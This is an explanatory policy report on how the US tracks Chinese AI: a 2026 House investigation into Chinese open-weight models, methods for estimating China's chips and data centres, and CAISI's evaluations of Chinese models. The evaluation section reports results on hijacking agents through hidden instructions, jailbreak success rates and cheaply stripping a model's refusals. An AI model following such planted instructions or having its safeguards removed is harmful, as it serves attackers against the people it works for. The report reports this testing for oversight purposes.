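Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, opened a joint inquiry without needing a new law. It began on 29 April 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), and they published a 50-page report on 20 November. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says they studied where Chinese open-weight models come from, how developers train them and how companies acquire them. The committees first sent letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and added DoorDash in July.

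The report has five findings, and the evidence for them varies a lot in quality.

The best-supported finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the details, most of which came from the companies themselves. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending records would reveal little of this use. The figures are probably sound, because companies have no obvious reason to exaggerate a practice that Congress is criticising.

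Three companies are a small sample, which the committees call "illustrative, not exhaustive". For the wider economy, they cite a download count. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, gives this figure as 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because people can download models they never use and a company can serve millions of customers from a single download.

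The committees also found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance are driving adoption of Chinese models, and that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative. They cite an independent ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Readers can check such a ranking, but it does not show whether a cheaper or weaker American model would be good enough for a support chatbot.

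The committees' third finding is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The main evidence is an advisory of 8 September from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The advisory is good reason to believe the campaigns happened, but it doesn't show how much the developers gained from them, so it doesn't support the word "much" in the finding. The committees also cite a press report that American companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories, but they present the figure as unconfirmed.

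The chairmen quote Chinese documents to support their claim that Beijing uses open-weight models to make other countries dependent on it. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state researchers who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Sceptics can look up these public statements, but they are better evidence of what the state wants than of why each company publishes its models, since a young company might do so just to win users. DoorDash's evidence also weakens the warning about dependence. The company said that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

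Finally, the committees argue that the risks are growing as the models improve. They report that someone could cut the rate at which Zhipu's newest model refuses harmful requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, for an estimated $4,400. Other laboratories can repeat that experiment because the weights are public. But people can strip the safeguards from American open-weight models too, so the argument is as much about open weights as about China. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, a problem more specific to China.

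The committees also looked at Chinese military procurement. A July tender for an army cyber training facility required DeepSeek's models to be integrated, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Procurement records are some of the best public evidence of what the Chinese army wants from AI, though a tender does not show that the finished system works.

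The report makes 12 recommendations. Those on tracking would create a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The committees' best example of why such a list is needed is Anysphere, which built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A bill of materials would help honest sellers inform their customers, but a dishonest seller could leave a model out, so someone would still have to identify undisclosed models independently.

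The longest group of recommendations covers sharing threat information and strengthening defences. The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, a step that would do the most to turn a single inquiry into continuing monitoring. In an interview for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research group, praised the report for explaining the risks of leaving the market for cheap open models to China.

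The recommendations are not binding, and the precedent the chairmen cite is discouraging. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Telephone companies, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

The report also has a classified annex. If the annex contains the evidence on distillation, members of Congress can check the committees' weakest public argument, but outside researchers cannot.

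### Which assessment would tell Congress most?

| | Intelligence estimate | State Department report | House investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | National Intelligence Council, with the agencies | State Department, probably with help from CAISI | Two chairmen and their committees' staff |
| Access to secrets | Direct, including raw intelligence | Through its own intelligence bureau and other agencies | Whatever agencies disclose in briefings |
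| Independence from the executive | Low, though agencies can record dissents | Low | High, but the chairmen have policies to promote |
| Speed | 180 days after a law that Congress has not passed | About June 2027 at the earliest | 205 days, with no new law |
| Public value | Perhaps none, since the bill requires no public version | High if State publishes scores that others can check | High for use in America, lower for Chinese capability |

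The House investigation was most informative about how American companies use Chinese models, which intelligence agencies are badly placed to study. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) could reveal more about Chinese laboratories, but H.R. 6909 would direct much of the agencies' effort to assessing bias, which outsiders can test for themselves. If Congress wants only one estimate, it should probably ask about secret training runs, military use and how far Chinese developers have automated their research.

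One-time reports suit questions whose answers change slowly, such as why Beijing supports open-weight models. They are a poor way to follow capability, and they don't save time compared with annual reports. Under the U.S. Senate version of the China AI Power Report Act, the first annual report would also be due within 180 days, and Congress would get three more to compare it with.

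## Estimating China's chips and data centres from outside

The China AI Power Report Act would make the Commerce Department publish how many AI chips China's leading producers make each year. Those producers have little reason to share the number, so analysts have to estimate it from outside. Some look at the factories and calculate how many chips China could make, while others look at the data centres and calculate how many it seems to be running.

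### From wafers to finished chips

A chip factory prints circuits onto round silicon wafers, usually 30 centimetres across, and cuts each wafer into rectangles called dies. The basic estimate multiplies four numbers:

Chips made = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × share used for AI

The Ascend 950 is Huawei's main AI chip for 2026. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of them. According to the research group Epoch AI, each Ascend 950 contains two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A wafer has room for roughly 140 such dies.

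SMIC's yield is a trade secret, so an outside estimate could assume that 20% to 40% of the dies work and that between a sixth and a third of the wafers go to this chip.

- Low case: 720,000 wafers a year × 140 × 20% × 1/6 = 3.4 million dies, or 1.7 million chips.
- High case: 720,000 wafers a year × 140 × 40% × 1/3 = 13.4 million dies, or 6.7 million chips.

Multiplying two inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of two gives an estimate with a fourfold range, and a third such input would widen it to eightfold. If the errors in two inputs are unrelated, they are unlikely to both be at their extremes, so the plausible range is closer to 2.7-fold than fourfold.

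Even the low case is probably too high, because the formula leaves out memory. A good estimate works out how many chips the supply of each component allows and uses the lowest number. Most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies beside the processor that feed it data quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch therefore estimates Huawei's output from the memory it can get. In 2026 that would be enough for about 1.5 million chips: 750,000 Ascend 950s with slower memory, 320,000 with high-bandwidth memory (a quarter of them using smuggled parts), and 430,000 older Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

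Sales of chipmaking equipment help with the first number in the formula, since a factory can't process more wafers than its machines allow. But they show a factory's capacity rather than its actual output, and they miss machines that Chinese companies build themselves. SemiAnalysis adds that Huawei is building its own factories, some outside the export controls. Timing is another source of error. Epoch allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, so much of the silicon that enters a factory in autumn counts towards the next year's output.

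### Teardowns, revenue and trade records

In a teardown, engineers buy a product, open it and examine the parts under a microscope. According to a December letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), the analysis firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910C and found that the key components came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, although Huawei had presented the chip as a rival to Nvidia's. Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) describes a later teardown of a Huawei phone, which showed that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made real progress in shrinking its circuits. Teardowns are hard to fake and good at showing who made a chip and how, but they can't show how many exist.

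Company accounts can help in estimating the number of chips. Nvidia reports its sales to investors, but Huawei has no public shareholders and discloses less. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. At the price Epoch assumes for the best version of the Ascend 950, about $20,000, that would buy 600,000 chips, far fewer than 1.5 million. The revenue and chip figures could still both be right if the simpler versions are much cheaper, or if Huawei keeps many chips for its own data centres. Large orders are also evidence. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that Huawei could not fill an order for a one-gigawatt site from existing stock, so a firm commitment would suggest that it can manufacture at scale.

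Customs records show legal shipments between countries. From these records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

Customs records don't capture smuggled chips accurately, so estimates of diverted chips rely mostly on indictments and journalism. These sources cover only the smugglers who were caught or reported on, and an analyst has to guess how many others there were. Epoch AI's central estimate is somewhat higher than those of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk, but it is well within their ranges. This agreement is limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because researchers who use the same court cases will have the same gaps in their data.

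The Commerce Department can see from export licence applications which Chinese customers want which chips, and for what stated purpose. This helps it spot demand early. But an approved licence doesn't prove that the chips arrived, and a buyer who plans to evade the controls won't apply.

Secret collection could fill some of these gaps. A well-placed source at SMIC could supply measured yields in place of the guess, and intercepted orders could show where finished chips went. But a source may be wrong or planted, and it isn't publicly clear how much of this evidence the agencies have. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to add up the country's total from open sources, and expresses the hope that the government "secretly maintains a credible estimate".

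### Two hundred thousand, eight hundred thousand or a few million

Congress has already received official estimates of Huawei's output, and they show that such numbers can mislead when their terms are undefined. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that on 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House hearing that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Kessler also warned against a false sense of security. Bill Huizenga, later a sponsor of the China AI Power Report Act, had asked whether this was the government's formal projection and whether it covered all Chinese AI chips or only Huawei's. According to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, Kessler answered that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity" would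 be "at or below 200,000".

Independent estimates for the same year are about four times as high. Epoch puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 units. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, according to The Decoder, which also reports that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made at TSMC. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that stock alone would be enough for about 1.4 million chips.

The stockpile probably explains much of the disagreement. In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) took the official figure to mean chips that Huawei could make "indigenously", while the independent analysts counted every finished chip. 3DTested reports that the bank JP Morgan estimated Chinese factories would supply Huawei with 600,000 to 650,000 large dies in 2025, enough for 300,000 to 325,000 two-die chips. That is much closer to Kessler's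 number. But 200,000 was the wrong answer for a member of Congress who wanted to know how many AI chips China would have at the end of the year.

Six months later, the administration had decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Bloomberg reported that the decision took account of estimates that Huawei's capacity for the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, disputed this in the December letter and asked to see the underlying analysis. The high estimate supported the case for selling more chips, whereas the low one in June had supported the claim that export controls were working. Officials may have believed both, but Congress had no published method for checking either.

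To compare chips of different strength, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) with the same peak speed. Some use the newer and faster Nvidia B300 in the same way. The estimates for 2025 and 2026 then look like this:

| Who made the estimate | Year | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 2025 | Huawei's capacity for Ascend chips | 200,000 at most |
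| JP Morgan | 2025 | Large dies for Huawei from Chinese factories | 600,000–650,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | All finished Ascend chips | 800,000 |
| Officials cited by Bloomberg | 2026 | Huawei's capacity for the 910C | "A few million" |
| JP Morgan | 2026 | Large dies for Huawei from Chinese factories | 800,000–850,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | All finished Ascend chips | 1.5 million, or 880,000 H100-equivalents |
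| Institute for Progress | 2026 | Huawei's output | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents |

The last estimate, from a Washington think tank, appears in Feith's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee and amounts to about 1–2% of American production. Epoch's estimate is a little under 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the upper end of its confidence range. The estimate depends heavily on which memory the analyst counts. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch thinks Huawei's output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's.

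These disagreements don't matter for some decisions, because no figure in the table puts Huawei close to Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. If the officials were right and Huawei made three million 910Cs in 2026, that would equal 1.8 million H100s, or about 8% of Epoch's estimate for Nvidia.

For other decisions, the error could change the outcome. In the August letter, Moolenaar proposed limiting chip sales so that China's total compute stays at or below 10% of America's. Commerce would apply the limit using an annual assessment in which the intelligence agencies had medium or high confidence. By Epoch's customs-based estimates, China already has about 14% as much compute as the United States, which is over the limit. If China's true share of world compute were 7% instead of Epoch's 10%, it would be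 just under the limit. Analysts could easily make an error of that size when they have to guess how many chips were smuggled.

### Reading a data centre from above

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a large data centre has to get rid of it through equipment that satellites can usually see. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts use this. They look for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They then identify the type of cooling unit, count the fans, measure their diameter and calculate:

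Power for computers = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = power for computers ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

At a Google site in Omaha, analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch mistook a Microsoft site's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size.

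Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Images show land being cleared in October 2023 and the first building finished by June 2025. Analysts concluded that this building was running from the coloured streaks its moving fans left in the picture. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above its cooling towers but none above the next building, where a crane was still working. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. After a third building opened in August, Epoch estimated that the campus had 170 megawatts of power for computers and chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

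The power figure is more reliable than the chip figure, because a satellite can't see which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes an American site with 946 megawatts and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as much compute per megawatt as Horinger. If Huawei's buildings held smuggled Nvidia chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the same 170 megawatts could support about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts assume the site uses Ascend chips because Huawei owns it, which is a sensible inference but not something the image shows.

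Satellite counts also miss a lot. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%, and most of the sites in it are American. Analysts can check public building or air-quality permits for many American sites, but often can't for sites abroad. In China, substations are often inside buildings, where satellites can't see them. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound, and left planned Chinese projects out of a chart for lack of information. Still, satellite images don't depend on a company's honesty, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes them as a useful independent check on permits and corporate announcements.

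Infrared images also help show whether a site is in use. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a busy data centre stays at nearly the same temperature day and night. They also warn that satellites probably can't distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones. Electricity records would show the load more directly, but foreign governments don't normally have them. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) suggest obtaining grid data through espionage.

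### From chips to training compute

To estimate how large a model a site could train, analysts use a second formula:

Training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. The Horinger campus has a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If Huawei used the whole campus for one training run at 20% utilisation for 60 days, the run would take 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% utilisation for 120 days, it would take 6.6 × 10²⁶.

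Both cases assume that the chips can train models. Epoch recounts that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Software problems like this can push a site's useful training compute towards zero, however many chips it contains. The owner may also use most of the chips to serve customers rather than to train models, and Epoch notes that the user of a data centre is often secret.

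### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A Chinese company can train a model on chips in another country by renting them through a cloud service. Customs data would place those chips in the country where the data centre is, and a satellite survey of China would miss them. Epoch's smuggling estimate also leaves them out, because American rules generally allowed such rentals. In his August letter, Moolenaar called remote access a loophole and asked for the same technical limit on rented chips as on exported ones.

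Since 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Licence applications could give the department its first systematic view of this market. If applicants have to state the site, the number of chips and the customer, officials could add up how much compute each Chinese developer rents.

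That would still measure capacity rather than use. Moolenaar suggested that cloud companies check their customers' identities and keep a log of each computing job. With such logs, the department could tell a long training run from thousands of small customer requests. But a Chinese developer could rent through a foreign subsidiary or middleman, or spread its work over many providers so that none supplies a significant amount. The rule's two possible uses also conflict, because if the department refuses most applications, Chinese companies will have more reason to hide what they rent, and the department will learn less.

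### How well could anyone find a hidden data centre?

These methods assume that China isn't hiding its data centres. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined what happens as sites get smaller and their owners try to conceal them. They had a possible international AI treaty in mind, but an intelligence agency faces the same physical limits.

Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly 10,000 H100s. In the single study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on for this figure, a computer program recognised every data centre above that size but missed all four below it, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Nobody had tried to hide the data centres in the study. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment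 would make it impossible to rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Researchers also looked at the supply of chips. They could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable with more work, but perhaps a million are not, which gives a rough upper limit on the number of chips in the largest hidden cluster.

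A large data centre would be hard to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would be most likely to detect the site during construction, and maintenance might reveal it later. Underground sites would be easier to maintain, and a state could disguise the digging as mining or civil engineering, but the finished sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones.

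Electricity data could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied clusters of only 16 H100s on the American grid. Each would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, including cooling, or as much as 20 households. Almost no American commercial buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts draw power this steadily, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out.

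Utilities already do something similar. To find cannabis growers who were stealing power, British Columbia's power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what the meters recorded. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each about as large as a 16-chip cluster, and the company eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A cluster that draws its power through a large factory's meter is much harder to find. Parshall calculates that in many scenarios inspectors would have to make about 30,000 site visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster in a secret network. That is similar to the number of workplace safety inspections in the United States each year. The estimate is encouraging for a country that wants to police its own territory, but much less helpful for watching China, where the United States has neither the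 meter data nor the right to inspect.

How much hidden sites matter depends on what Congress wants to know. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would barely change an estimate of China's total compute, but one with 50,000 could train a powerful model that no one outside knew about.

### Should agencies track compute like fissile material?

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend that intelligence agencies find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they use it, much as the agencies track fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. The agencies would use human sources, intercepted communications, satellite and infrared images, and an accounting of the chip supply chain. This is the twelfth of 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, which the Institute for Progress published in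 August.

Fist and colleagues want outside estimates of China's chips and data centres mainly because a future agreement to slow AI research would depend on them. Inspectors can monitor the data centres a country declares, but the agreement is worth little if the country has undeclared ones. They also think AI could advance so fast that governments need a deal before anyone has built good inspection technology. Intelligence agencies would then have to do most of the checking, as they did for earlier nuclear treaties.

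The comparison with fissile material works well for production, because few places can make either product. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. An agency that watches these companies can count most chips as they are made, which is far easier than searching for them later. China's own factories are the main exception, and they are growing.

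Outside estimates work less well once the chips leave the factory. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what governments have told it about their nuclear activities, as Wasil and colleagues note. China has made no such declaration about its chips, so American agencies would have nothing to check their estimates against. Even with a treaty, a country could hide chips in secret rooms at its declared data centres, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). AI chips are also harder to track than plutonium because they have many ordinary commercial uses and can be rented over the internet.

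Chip stocks are in one respect easier to estimate than plutonium stocks, because chips go out of date. Plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, so an error in an old inventory never stops mattering. Epoch estimates that new AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months, so a batch of chips that analysts missed three years ago is now a small part of the total.

The most serious problem is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year. Parshall uses a current rate of improvement of about threefold a year. The same study calculates that a covert run of 10²⁷ operations over two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, which a satellite could detect. If the trend continued, training an equally capable model would need about 11 megawatts a year later and less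 than 4 after two years, well below the size that satellites reliably find. Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability, since a developer can copy some of a model's abilities without repeating the original training.

Counting chips is therefore a poor way to tell whether China can build a model with a particular dangerous skill. It is a better guide to how China compares with the United States, because American developers benefit from greater efficiency too. If both sides can train the same model with a third of the compute, the side with ten times as many chips can still run ten times as many experiments.

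## Government tests of Chinese AI models

Anyone who can run a Chinese model can test what it can do, which counting chips can't show. In the US government, this testing is done by CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department's NIST. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists leading assessments of American and "adversary" systems among the centre's tasks. The centre took the name CAISSI after a directive of 29 September 2026, described in The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026). NIST's website now uses both names.

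CAISI published six evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. They are the closest thing Congress has to regular official monitoring of Chinese AI, though no law appears to set a timetable for them.

### Six evaluations in a year

CAISI first tested three DeepSeek models. It compared them with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. The 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

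DeepSeek's models were also much easier to misuse. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

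In December 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks. The model solved 40% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, but slightly outscored GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. It agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% when asked in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem.

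The next evaluation, in May 2026, covered DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) compared it with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. But V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks in the cost comparison, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, released GLM-5.2 in June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described it as a rival to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agentic work, at roughly half the running cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was less impressed. The table gives its main scores, in percent:

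| Benchmark and who built it | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks on a web browser's code (Carnegie Mellon University) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking puzzles (CAISI, from an Arizona State University collection) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (CAISI, not public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
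| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing software faults (OpenAI) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science (New York University researchers) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: advanced school mathematics (CAISI) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Every model scores close to 100% in mathematics, so the test no longer distinguishes them. The Chinese models fall behind on long practical tasks, such as building an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw).

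GLM-5.2 did better on security than earlier Chinese models. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, but CAISI's automated search for new attacks succeeded more against it than against closed American models. It refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

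A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench. It did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. The assessment also describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and a real attacker may need only one success. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it.

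The latest evaluation, from September, ranked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

CAISI did not report testing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 for political slant. The Commerce Department would need such tests again if Congress passed the China AI Power Report Act.

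### What downloadable weights make possible

CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 closely because Zhipu had published the weights. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran the model on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings. It did the same with DeepSeek V4. The developers could not see the questions, alter the model during the test or cut off access, and CAISI can repeat the test whenever it likes. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing some of the developers' published scores.

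Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3's weights when the two institutes tested it, which limited their evaluation. They ran only a few tests because of the way the model was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking skill on ExploitBench alone. That estimate therefore had a wider margin of error than those for other models.

Chinese developers may stop publishing their best models. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to complete safety checks, and said it would offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. If a developer kept the weights to itself, CAISI would have to send its questions to servers the developer controls. A developer that recognised the tester could supply a weaker or better-behaved version of the model.

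Even with the weights, testers learn little about how a developer made the model, such as which chips it used. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Testers can get the number of parameters from the files, but they know the number of tokens only if the developer discloses it.

CAISI also can't test a model that a Chinese laboratory uses only internally, or one that the Chinese army has trained further on secret data. Its results are best read as a minimum for what the army's models can do, because the army can download a public model and improve it.

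Within these limits, the tests are fast. CAISI published its results on Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about a month after each model came out, whereas an annual report could take more than a year to mention a new model.

### Can a Commerce Department office judge foreign rivals fairly?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and CAISI's mandate includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said when announcing the first DeepSeek results that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A reader in Beijing, or a sceptical member of Congress, could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have published results less favourable to American models.

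The cost figures from 2025 are the easiest to criticise. NIST said that GPT-5-mini, a small and cheap American model, rather than GPT-5, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* soon lost this distinction, reporting that DeepSeek had higher operating costs than "leading U.S. models".

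For its cost comparison with DeepSeek V4, CAISI said it excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. That is a sensible way to find a close substitute, but the result is little help to a customer choosing between V4 and the best American model. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison omits money spent on failed attempts. It used the developers' list prices, which someone running V4 on their own machines would not pay.

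CAISI has a better defence of its capability tests. It says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which stops it from picking the ones where Chinese models do badly. It used a special prompt from Zhipu for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower. It has also published findings that favour Chinese developers, including V4's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

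The safeguard tests are harder to interpret. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' extra filters switched on, but added none to the Chinese models, because a person who downloads the weights gets none. This is the right comparison for judging the danger of a published model, but CAISI warns that tests through Zhipu's own online service might give different results.

Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench because CAISI keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train on them. Congress could ask CAISI to have an allied institute repeat its private tests. UK AISI, for example, has tested both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 with its own hacking tasks.

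### How to calculate a capability lag

A capability lag is the time between one country's models reaching a level of performance and another country's models reaching it:

Lag = release date of the Chinese model − date when an American model first performed as well

The difficult part is deciding what "as well" means across many tests. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then:

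p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the test results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 used results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models and gave equal weight to five subjects. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

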